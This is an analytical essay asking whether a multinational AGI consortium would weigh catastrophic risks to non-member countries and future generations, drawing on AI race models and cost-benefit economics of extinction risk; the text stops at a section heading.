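# Would an international AI consortium take account of risks to outsiders and future generations?

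## What is an AI consortium, and what would it mean for it to internalize a risk?

An AI consortium is a group of states that jointly owns and governs a project to build the most advanced, or frontier, AI. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several since 2023, mostly as a way out of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) among a handful of companies backed by the United States and China. AGI is roughly AI that can do nearly all paid work, and do it more cheaply than people. The member states would pool their money, chips and scientists in the project, and most designs would also forbid anyone else to train systems of the same size.

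Supporters favor a consortium partly because of cost. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects the computing clusters behind leading systems to need hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, more than almost any company could raise. But supporters put more weight on having time for caution. If a developer has close rivals, each month it spends on caution gives them a chance to overtake it. A sole developer, one with no rival close enough to force its pace, can stop and lose much less.

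Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis build their proposal on this in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Their consortium would first try to match the capabilities of existing systems using designs it could prove safe. It would then expand capability slowly if that worked, or stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough if it didn't. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) adds that a worldwide cap on computing power would let MAGIC do its research "without getting locked into a dangerous race". In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill similarly argues that even a power to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. He would have the project fund training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down at crucial points.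 He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner.

So supporters expect a consortium to pause near a dangerous threshold, a level of capability beyond which further scaling carries a substantial risk of catastrophe. Formal models of AI races support this expectation. But the lack of a rival removes only one motive for scaling past the threshold instead of waiting for better safety. The members still stand to gain from success, and they still have to decide whose losses to weigh against that gain. Belfield goes further than the argument from time. He writes that companies "do not have to internalise externalities and risks", whereas a national or allied project does. Whether a group of states would do so depends a good deal on who is in the group and who gains from its success.

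### Who would belong, and who would gain

MAGIC would have the most open membership. The United States and China might start it with a few supporting countries, but Hausenloy and colleagues want an early, credible commitment that every other nation can take part. Signatories would share the benefits equitably. The first benefits would be scientific results such as medical advances, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. If general-purpose systems later proved controllable, signatories would also share the gains from automating much of the world's work. States that stayed out would face export controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments could ever agree to this.

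Belfield proposes a small partnership between the United States, leading Western companies and democratic allies such as the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, France, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He would exclude China because he judges the risk of espionage and theft too high. The United States would make the final decisions, get the greatest access and gain the most, much as it does in the program that built the F-35 fighter with allied money. Belfield discusses what everyone else would get in a footnote, where he notes that all people bear some of the risk and so have a fair claim to some of the benefit, but that many international agreements look more like deals. He leaves it to further research to determine what the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, could bring to such a deal.

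MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" is named after Intelsat, the consortium of states that built a global satellite network from the 1960s on. The proposed consortium's nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which hold essential parts of the chip supply chain. The 2024 revision of the United Nations' *World Population Prospects* puts their combined population in mid-2025 at about 766 million, or 9.3 percent of the world's 8.23 billion people. The United States accounts for 347 million of the 766 million.

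The founding countries would hold 67 percent of the equity, with 52 percent going to the United States and 15 percent to the other eight combined. MacAskill reserves another 10 percent for countries "in good standing", which mainly means they have agreed not to train their own frontier models. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent, and he would encourage China to join. Countries in good standing that stayed outside would also get cheap but restricted access to the models, trade in AI products and a promise that the project will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Any other country would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but argues that it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

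If the whole reserved tenth went to people outside the nine founders, and they also bought every share on offer, a resident of a founding state would still hold about 20 times as much equity as a resident of anywhere else. If they bought none, the ratio would be about 65. These figures give a sense of how unequal the split would be, but they overstate the difference in net gain, because founders pay for their shares and people who own no equity would still benefit from cheaper goods and new medicines.

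*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of forecasters, is instead a year-by-year story of what the group thinks governments should do, which it calls Plan A. Hamamoto (2026) retells the main events in *What Is AI 2040?*, a column for the Japanese company TIMEWELL. In the story, the United States and China strike a verified deal in 2029, and most of the world joins what becomes the Consortium. Capability rises under joint limits until 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field and scaling pauses. In 2040, scaling resumes toward superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at everything. This Consortium is more a regulator than an owner, because companies continue to train models in data centers that both powers inspect. But its members still decide together how capable AI may become, so they face the same choice as the owners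 of a joint project.

Membership in the consortium is a poor guide to who gains under Plan A. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the other countries as observers with barely a vote, who follow the rules in exchange for data centers, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Hamamoto reports that in the scenario every American adult receives a dividend of $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, while people outside the United States average $1,200 and $9,000 in the same years. The scenario calls this "a concession to political reality" and does not defend it as fair. Alexander's figures for Americans differ somewhat ($25,000 in 2033, $1.6 million in 2035), and the scenario has been revised since its release, so the exact sums are less reliable than the size of the gap.

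The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a more basic worry. Plan A is meant to avoid the incentives of competing companies, but nothing guarantees that a real intergovernmental body would have better ones. One of Plan A's authors replied that open research and mutual checks would improve on the status quo even if nations otherwise improvised case by case. That may well be right, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the Consortium would weigh everyone's losses.

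As of December 2026 no such consortium exists. Companies still train the leading systems, and the government AI safety institutes that Belfield hoped to build on test models rather than develop them. Even a treaty limiting training is still hypothetical, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, has to assume one in order to ask how it should end. The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but does not expect it to happen. Hamamoto reports that the group puts the chance at 3 to 15 percent, while Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, give 5 to 20 percent. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* makes a more modest proposal, a partnership of middle-sized "bridge powers". That consortium would have larger rivals, so it would lack the freedom to pause that supporters of a single project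 have in mind.

### Costs that fall on someone else

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. A factory owner who empties waste into a river saves money but harms the fishing villages downstream. Internalizing that cost means counting it as if it were one's own. A tax or a lawsuit can lead the owner to do this by making them pay for the damage, and an owner who cares about the villagers may do it unprompted.

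Members of an AI consortium would bear some of the risk they create. Finke holds that the important risks threaten all of humanity, whichever states develop AI, and if advanced AI killed everyone, the members' own people would die too. This gives a consortium a strong reason to be careful and makes Belfield's claim plausible. But self-interested members would count only their own people's deaths. For MacAskill's nine founders, those would be 9 percent of the deaths among people now alive, and the other 91 percent would be an externality.

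Benefits also spill over to outsiders. A cure found by the consortium would help patients in countries that never joined, and purely self-interested members would give that no weight either. The size of these spillovers is disputed. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, warns that the Global South may take part in the AI transformation "on the cost side alone", supplying data, energy and minerals while the owners of the infrastructure collect the productivity gains.

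Wider membership would reduce the externality but not eliminate it, because even if every state joined, harm to people not yet born would still fall outside the group. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that most beings with moral status are future beings, and that neither a coalition of democracies nor a global democracy would represent them.

### The highest risk worth taking

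Suppose a consortium has reached a dangerous threshold. If it presses ahead, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe with total loss *L*. Otherwise the project succeeds, with total gain *G*. Let pausing count as zero, so that gain and loss both measure changes from staying put. The expected value of pressing ahead is then

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

and this is positive as long as *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). That fraction is the acceptable risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the decision-maker still prefers to press ahead. When the possible loss equals the possible gain, it is one half. When the loss is nine times the gain, it is one in ten.

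The answer depends on whose gains and losses are counted in *G* and *L*. Suppose the world has 100 people, 10 of them members of the consortium. In a catastrophe, every person loses 10 units. Success gives each member 5 units and each outsider 1.

| Whose outcomes count | Total gain *G* | Total loss *L* | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 members | 50 | 100 | 50/150 = 33% |
| The 90 outsiders | 90 | 900 | 90/990 = 9% |
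| All 100 people | 140 | 1,000 | 140/1,140 = 12% |

At any risk between 12 and 33 percent, self-interested members take a gamble that is bad for the hundred people as a whole. At 15 percent, the members can expect to gain 27.5 units in total and the outsiders to lose 58.5. The units are invented, but the probability is plausible. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry out Plan A. He still favors the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. The formula, by contrast, compares the gamble with a pause that leaves everyone as they were.

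A pause might also be worth more than zero if it let the members collect most of the prize later at lower risk. If waiting is worth *W*, the highest risk they would accept falls to (*G* − *W*)/(*G* + *L*). If waiting were worth 20 units to the ten members, they would accept a risk of up to 20 percent instead of 33.

Ignoring outsiders leads members to accept too much risk only when outsiders would gain less, relative to what they could lose, than members would. That difference, not the number of people ignored, causes the gap between 33 and 12 percent. If success gave each outsider 5 units, the same as a member, the total for all 100 people would be a gain of 500 against a loss of 1,000. The acceptable risk would then be 33 percent, exactly what the members would choose for themselves. They would still be ignoring nine-tenths of the losses, but they would also be ignoring nine-tenths of the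 gains, so the two omissions would cancel out. If success gave each outsider 8 units, the acceptable risk for everyone would rise to 770/1,770, or 44 percent, and members who considered only themselves would be too cautious.

How a consortium divides the gains therefore matters at least as much as how many states join. If every state joined MAGIC and received an equal share, its members could act only in their own interest and still choose roughly what people alive today would want. MacAskill's reserved tenth and trade privileges improve outsiders' ratio of gain to loss, though he offers them mainly to give other countries less reason to steal models or cut corners on safety. Plan A is harder to judge, because its hundredfold gap in dividends is measured in dollars rather than well-being, and $9,000 a year would transform the life of someone in a very poor country.

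Outsiders would also have to account for the chance that they never receive their share. Forethought considers it possible that the first project to build AGI would gain such an advantage that handing power back to anyone else would be "the project's choice". If a consortium were in that position, any dividend it had promised would depend on its members' continued willingness to pay, and the more outsiders doubted that willingness, the less they could expect to gain.

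## Why do race models expect a sole developer to be careful?

The argument that a sole developer would be careful goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that later work on AI races still cites. The paper, which was published in a journal in 2016, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on safety. The model is simple enough to work through by hand.

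### How a race makes teams careless

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Its value is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum *µ* equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Lowering safety can easily decide the race when *µ* is small, but it gains a team little when *µ* is large, because capability then mostly decides who wins.

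The winner's choice of safety determines *s*, the probability that its AI works. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same *s*. If one team shaves a tiny amount *ε* off its safety, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team can expect to gain *ε* × *s* × *e*/*µ*. But it had a one in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε* for nothing, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

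*s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety of one half and face a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80 percent chance. If enmity falls by half, the risk disappears for two teams and drops to 60 percent for five.

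### A team with nobody to race

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, but they never work out what a single team would do. Their formula doesn't apply to that case, because it assumes that a less careful team has a better chance of winning, and a lone team wins whatever it does. Setting *n* = 1 anyway gives *µ*/*e*, which is less than full safety whenever *e* is larger than *µ*, even though the team has no rival to beat.

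A lone team gets 1 with probability *s* and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is *s*, which is highest at full safety. The model therefore implies that a sole developer would be perfectly careful, although the paper doesn't state this.

The paper comes closest to modelling a sole developer in the case where all the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *Δ* and has chosen a safety of *s*. To overtake, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety below *s* − *Δ*. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. It prefers defeat as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level of safety, and once *Δ* is as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe. So a consortium could have rivals and still be careful if its lead were big enough, and MacAskill hopes to gain such a lead through larger training runs.

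All this assumes that the only disadvantage of caution for a team is that it may fall behind in the race. A team that succeeds after a long wait gets the same payoff of 1 as a team that succeeds tomorrow. Concluding that the lone team's choice is also right for the world requires a further assumption that the team's losses can stand for everyone's. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, note that Armstrong and colleagues give every firm a payoff of zero in a disaster and so assume that it hits all firms equally. The model doesn't include payoffs for people outside the race.

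This omission doesn't matter when caution requires no sacrifice, because even a team that cares about nobody else picks full safety so as not to lose the prize in a disaster. When caution does require a sacrifice, the team stops short of full safety, and how far short depends on whose losses it counts.

### When waiting has a price

Even if a real consortium had no rivals, a delay would harm its members. They would wait longer for new medicines and economic growth, and some of their citizens would die in the meantime of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

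Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a learning curve that makes it easy to see what this does. After *τ* years of safety research, the probability *p* that the system causes a catastrophe has fallen to *e*^(−*λτ*), where *e* is now the mathematical constant and *λ* measures how quickly the research pays off. Suppose that success brings a sole developer a gain of *G*, that a catastrophe brings it a loss of *L*, and that it discounts later results at a yearly rate *r*. The value today of deploying after *τ* years is

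*e*^(−*rτ*) × [(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*]

Tan doesn't solve for the best date, but for a sole developer it takes only a line of calculus. The developer should wait until the probability of catastrophe has fallen to

*p*\* = *r*/(*r* + *λ*) × *G*/(*G* + *L*)

The second fraction is the acceptable risk defined earlier, the most risk the developer would take if it could learn nothing by waiting. The first fraction lowers that maximum because the developer does learn by waiting. Only a developer with no impatience, for whom *r* is zero, waits for full safety like the lone team in the race model.

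Suppose *λ* is 0.3, so that each year of research removes about a quarter of the remaining risk, and that the possible loss equals the possible gain. A developer with a discount rate of 3 percent waits a little over ten years and deploys at a risk of 4.5 percent. At a discount rate of 10 percent, it waits about seven years and deploys at a risk of 12.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a developer without rivals can be much more careful than a racer and still take a serious risk.

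### Where the pressure for speed comes from

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the haste caused by rivalry from the haste that would remain without it. Gan's model follows three labs through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. The danger grows as models get stronger, and it's greater if the labs reach a given level of capability quickly. But safety knowledge builds up month by month and reduces the danger at every later stage. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future business of all three.

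Gan measures a lab's haste by its "hurdle", the amount of hazard that one more month of delay would have to remove for the lab to accept the delay. When the total risk is small, a hurdle of 1 percent means roughly that the extra month must cut the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point.

Part of a racing lab's hurdle is ordinary discounting, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month, because profits that arrive later are worth less. Another part is the hazard externality. Each lab bears only a third of the losses that its own speed causes, so it demands three times as much safety in return for a month, which adds another 0.5 percent. The rest comes from the contest for a prize, the extra value of being the commercial leader. A lab that arrives early takes some of its rivals' chance of winning, though the prize goes to someone in any case. For *N* labs, the whole hurdle is

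*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

where *r* is now the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, the contest adds 7.5 percent and brings the total to about 8.3 percent a month.

If the three labs instead choose a common pace that maximizes their joint value, they bear all of the hazard between them and have no prize to win from each other. The hurdle falls to the 0.25 percent for discounting, which is 33 times lower. Setting *N* = 1 in the formula gives the same figure, so in this model a single merged project would be as patient as three jointly controlled labs.

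| Who sets the pace | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three separate labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Joint control | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Joint control, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The figures for racing labs are inputs to the model. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and chooses *κ* so that racing labs want to spend half their compute on research. Gan calls all of this an illustrative scenario, not an estimate of the real risk. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, joint control lowers it to 3.8 percent. The benefit of joint control also depends on steady progress in safety research. In a version of the model where the labs learn nothing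 about safety, neither racing labs nor a joint controller would slow down, because a slower takeoff only exposes them to danger for longer.

Rivalry matters a great deal in these results, but the share of the danger that comes from the prize for speed depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, close to the 6 percent under joint control. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the risk to 33 percent, and the prize then accounts for only the remaining 27 points. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and joint control, or 44 percent in the case that starts from a 25 percent risk. The two causes strengthen each other because a lab that bears a third of the damage gives three times the weight to every private reason for speed.

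The risk also depends on the number of labs racing and how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds. Two racing labs would face a 53 percent risk, and four or five would face 81 percent. If an early arrival improved a lab's odds only half as much, the risk for three labs would fall to 49 percent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) likewise finds that races between states are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

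Gan's hazard externality covers only the damage that the labs do to each other. Joint control removes this externality completely but still gives no weight to anyone else. Gan says that the joint optimum is not a social optimum, because it leaves out the benefits to consumers and any losses beyond the labs' own stakes. In the labs' calculation, human extinction is no greater a loss than the bankruptcy of all three companies. So the 6 percent is the risk that patient owners would accept if they considered only their own money, and we can infer little from it about the risk that the rest of the world would want them to accept.

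### How patient would a consortium be?

The risk falls from 75 to 6 percent only if the joint controller is willing to stretch 18 months into almost six years. If it can add at most 12 months, it achieves only about two-fifths of that reduction, leaving the risk at 47 percent. A consortium could easily face a limit like this, because its members' voters might lose patience or an outside rival might start to catch up.

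Impatience has a similar effect even without a deadline. In Gan's model, a joint controller stops delaying when another month would reduce the hazard by only as much as its discount rate. The calibration uses a rate of 3 percent a year. At 9 percent, the controller would stop at 55 months with a 12 percent risk, the same as three separate labs with no prize for speed. At 33 percent, it would accept a 33 percent risk. That rate would be extreme for a company, but a head of government with two years left in office may well act as if later benefits were worth very little.

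Joint control also has to cover all the important developers. When only one of the three labs in Gan's model slows to the joint pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what a rule for all three labs would achieve. A consortium of "bridge powers" would be in much the same position as that one lab.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, show that owners may want to press ahead even when nobody is pressuring them. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms can advance. There is no danger while the most advanced system is at or below the threshold. Above it, the firms run a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. They can avoid this risk by "pacing", or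 advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises, but they give up the growth in profits that faster development would bring.

Whether the firms pace depends on how the hazard compares with that growth. Suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold and racing makes both firms' profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster than pacing. Then both firms earn more by racing whenever the hazard is below 20 percent a year. A hazard just under that level implies a 63 percent chance of disaster within five years. A merged company with the same profits would have the same reason to race, so a merger would not improve safety.

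At somewhat higher hazards, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Joint control helps most in this range. At still higher hazards, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to the safe pace without merging. Fudenberg and Koh assume throughout that the firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. They note that if the firms also took account of the losses to society, pacing would be easier to sustain and both firms would race in fewer cases.

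Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that consolidation can improve outcomes, but only in some of the environments they study. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

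### When the rivals are states

A consortium would mostly bring together governments, which may care more about power than profit. Tan models two states that will both be ruined if either deploys a misaligned AGI. Each state compares going first with letting its rival go first. The expected loss from ruin is the same in both cases, so it does not affect the choice, however large it is.

If the winner takes everything, a racing state deploys as soon as AGI is worth more than *I*/*π*, where *I* is the cost of the investment and *π* is now the probability that the system is safe. A state that knows its rival is far behind can compare deploying with not deploying, so its own loss from ruin, *D*, counts again. It waits until AGI is worth (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*)/*π*. Tan's social planner counts the losses of both states, which replaces *D* with 2*D*. With an investment of 10, a loss of 100 and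 a 90 percent chance of safety, the racing state deploys when AGI is worth about 11, while the state without a close rival waits until it is worth about 22 and the planner until it is worth about 33.

The state without a close rival still deploys too early because it ignores the other state's losses. A consortium of the two would count both states' losses and so choose the same threshold as the planner. But the planner counts only those two states, so its threshold of 33 is right only if no other countries exist.

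States could get some of this benefit without merging their laboratories. In Tan's model, dividing the prize equally removes the reason to deploy first. Bova and colleagues add a promise to share any enormous profits to the original race model and find that the promise has the same effect as reducing enmity. Under arrangements like Plan A, companies continue to train their own models, so they might still race each other unless the deal also made winning less valuable.

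Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful about self-interest. In their model, two states each choose whether to race, with a 15 percent risk of losing control of superintelligence, or pause to make it safe. The harm to a state from losing control is *C* times the benefit of a safe victory. According to their formulas, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, can sustain a joint pause if *C* is above about 1.6 and each trusts the other to pause. *C* would have to be nearly 9 for a state to keep pausing while its rival raced.

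Tan's result looks very different because Tan studies a race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. Roussel and colleagues allow both states to stop. They also argue that experts, voters and governments have become more afraid of a loss of control since 2023, which would bring a voluntary moratorium closer. If they are right, states might not need a joint project to hold back.

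Their model gives the same answer as the original one for a state with no rival. As the leader's advantage grows, it prefers to pause at ever lower values of *C*, the cost of catastrophe, until it would pause even if *C* were zero. This happens because the only downside of a pause in the model is a lower chance of winning. The model leaves out the years of lost benefits, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds.

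*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also assumes no penalty for delay. In its model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology and decide when to deploy it and how powerful a version to use. Once a state has fully mastered the technology, deploying it can no longer cause a disaster, so a state with no competitor would wait until then. With a competitor, even safety research can backfire, because it may lead a state to deploy a more powerful version that it would otherwise have left alone. A weak competitor need not add much danger, however, because a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader.

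Stafford and colleagues note in their introduction that technological arms races also put the citizens of neutral countries at risk. They give the example of criminals who stole cyberweapons from the US government and used them around the world. But in their model, a disaster harms only the two competitors.

### How much safety comes from ending the race

There is some experimental evidence that rivalry makes people take risks they would otherwise avoid. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Differences in their general appetite for risk could not fully explain this. The result supports the idea that ending a race removes a source of danger, although players in an experiment are a poor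 guide to how governments behave.

The danger remaining after the race ends would depend mainly on what the consortium loses by waiting. If it loses nothing, ending the race is enough. If the danger is severe, research steadily reduces it, and the members can wait for years, ending the race could remove most of the risk even though they think only of themselves. It would achieve much less if they could wait only a few months, and it might achieve nothing if they stood to gain so much from speed that they would choose to run the risk anyway.

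The models also treat each developer as a single actor with fixed aims. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for states, since an American administration, for example, faces an election every four years. A consortium would have several such governments on its board. They might disagree about the size of the risk or compete for control of the finished system, and so continue part of the race inside the project.

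None of these models includes a payoff for outsiders, and ending the race wouldn't change whose losses the members count. The formula for a sole developer gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. In the earlier example, there are ten members and ninety outsiders, everyone has a 3 percent discount rate, and research removes about a quarter of the remaining risk each year. Members who consider only themselves would deploy after about eleven and a half years, at a risk of 3 percent. If they counted all one hundred people equally, they would wait until the fifteenth year, when the risk had fallen to 1.1 percent. Faster research or more patience would lower both risks, but the members would still accept 2.7 times as much risk as if they counted everyone.

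## How much extinction risk would self-interested members accept?

Even selfish members of a consortium would have a reason to be careful, because they would die in an extinction along with everyone else. How careful they would be depends on how much they value their own lives and on what AI could offer them in return for the risk.

### The price of staying alive

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. US agencies use about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US income per head (about $85,000). The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

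At the same price, it would make sense for a purely selfish American to give up Plan A's $45,000 dividend for 2032 in exchange for a pause that cut the chance of extinction by about half a percentage point.

Jones also models how much a country should spend on reducing the risk. The baseline case assumes a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. In the model, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. When Jones varies one assumption at a time, the best share ranges from 5.9 to 23.2 percent for a selfish population, and it reaches 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation. Across ten million random combinations of assumptions, the average is 8.1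 percent, though in a third of them it is best to spend nothing because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it.

These percentages don't fit the value of life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones's equations appear to compare the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years' spending. If all ten years count as a cost, a 1 percent risk justifies no spending under the baseline assumptions, and the risk would have to be about 10 percent to justify spending 15.8 percent of income. A 5 percent risk would justify spending about 8 percent. A risk of 5 percent is realistic, since Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

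Smaller sums are easier to defend. In an August 2025 talk, Jones suggested $100 billion a year, or a third of 1 percent of US income. This comes to about $300 per American, so it would be worthwhile if each year's spending lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 34,000.

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion using ordinary US cost-benefit analysis in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They assume that it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even with the Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life ($7 million) and a high discount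 rate of 7 percent, they put the benefit at $646 billion, of which $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that figure and more typical values for the other inputs, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. They chose the size of the reduction by judgment and admit that they don't fully defend it. But the package still pays for itself if it achieves only two-thirds of the 0.1-point reduction.

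A consortium could justify spending more than any one member could. Shulman and Thornley point out that a $1 trillion measure with the same effect would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition that shared the cost. If the nine founders of MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" all valued their citizens' lives as the United States does, the measure would be worth about $1.5 trillion to them, even on the most conservative assumptions.

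This is good evidence that selfish members would pay for safety research, testing and security. It is weaker evidence about whether they would stop at a dangerous threshold, because Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. If a consortium could stop, its main loss from doing so would be the benefits that more advanced AI might bring.

### When AI promises more income

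*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models the trade-off between faster growth from AI and the risk of extinction. In its simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Using AI for another year is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is about six. The ratio rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

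How fast the ratio rises depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The ratio reaches ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total risk of 33 percent. If people are more risk-averse, their well-being approaches a ceiling. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, each doubling of consumption halves the remaining distance to the ceiling. People then stop using the AI after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. With a coefficient of 3, they stop at a total risk of 2 percent.

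Even people with log utility would accept only so much risk. If the extinction risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, AI is worth using only when the ratio is below five. The ratio is already six, so they would never start using AI.

In a second model, all the risk comes at launch, and AI may also reduce the yearly death rate from 1 percent to half a percent. The table gives the highest risk at which launching is still worthwhile.

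| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited income | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost log utility | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Coefficient of 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Coefficient of 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The unlimited income in the middle column makes little difference to more risk-averse people. At a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the well-being that infinite wealth could provide, and ordinary economic growth would supply part of the rest.

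It isn't obvious which row best describes a consortium. Jones finds the log result for unlimited income unappealing and notes that economists mostly use higher coefficients. But the economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, infers a coefficient of only 0.3 to 0.8 from studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income. This is lower than under log utility, so people would be even more willing to gamble. However, those studies mostly concern small everyday risks, so they may be a poor guide to a decision that could kill everyone. Lashkari also suggests that people may dislike not knowing the odds. A consortium that planned for the worst plausible probability of disaster would be much more cautious than one that used its best guess.

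Wealth also affects how much risk people would accept. Someone who consumes half as much as the average American, but is otherwise like them and has a coefficient of 2, would accept a risk of 11 percent in the simplest model instead of 4 percent. If the consortium consisted of rich countries and everyone's income grew at the same rate, its members would therefore be more careful than many outsiders would like. But the people running the project could be less cautious than their fellow citizens. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones warns that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person.

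### When AI promises a longer life

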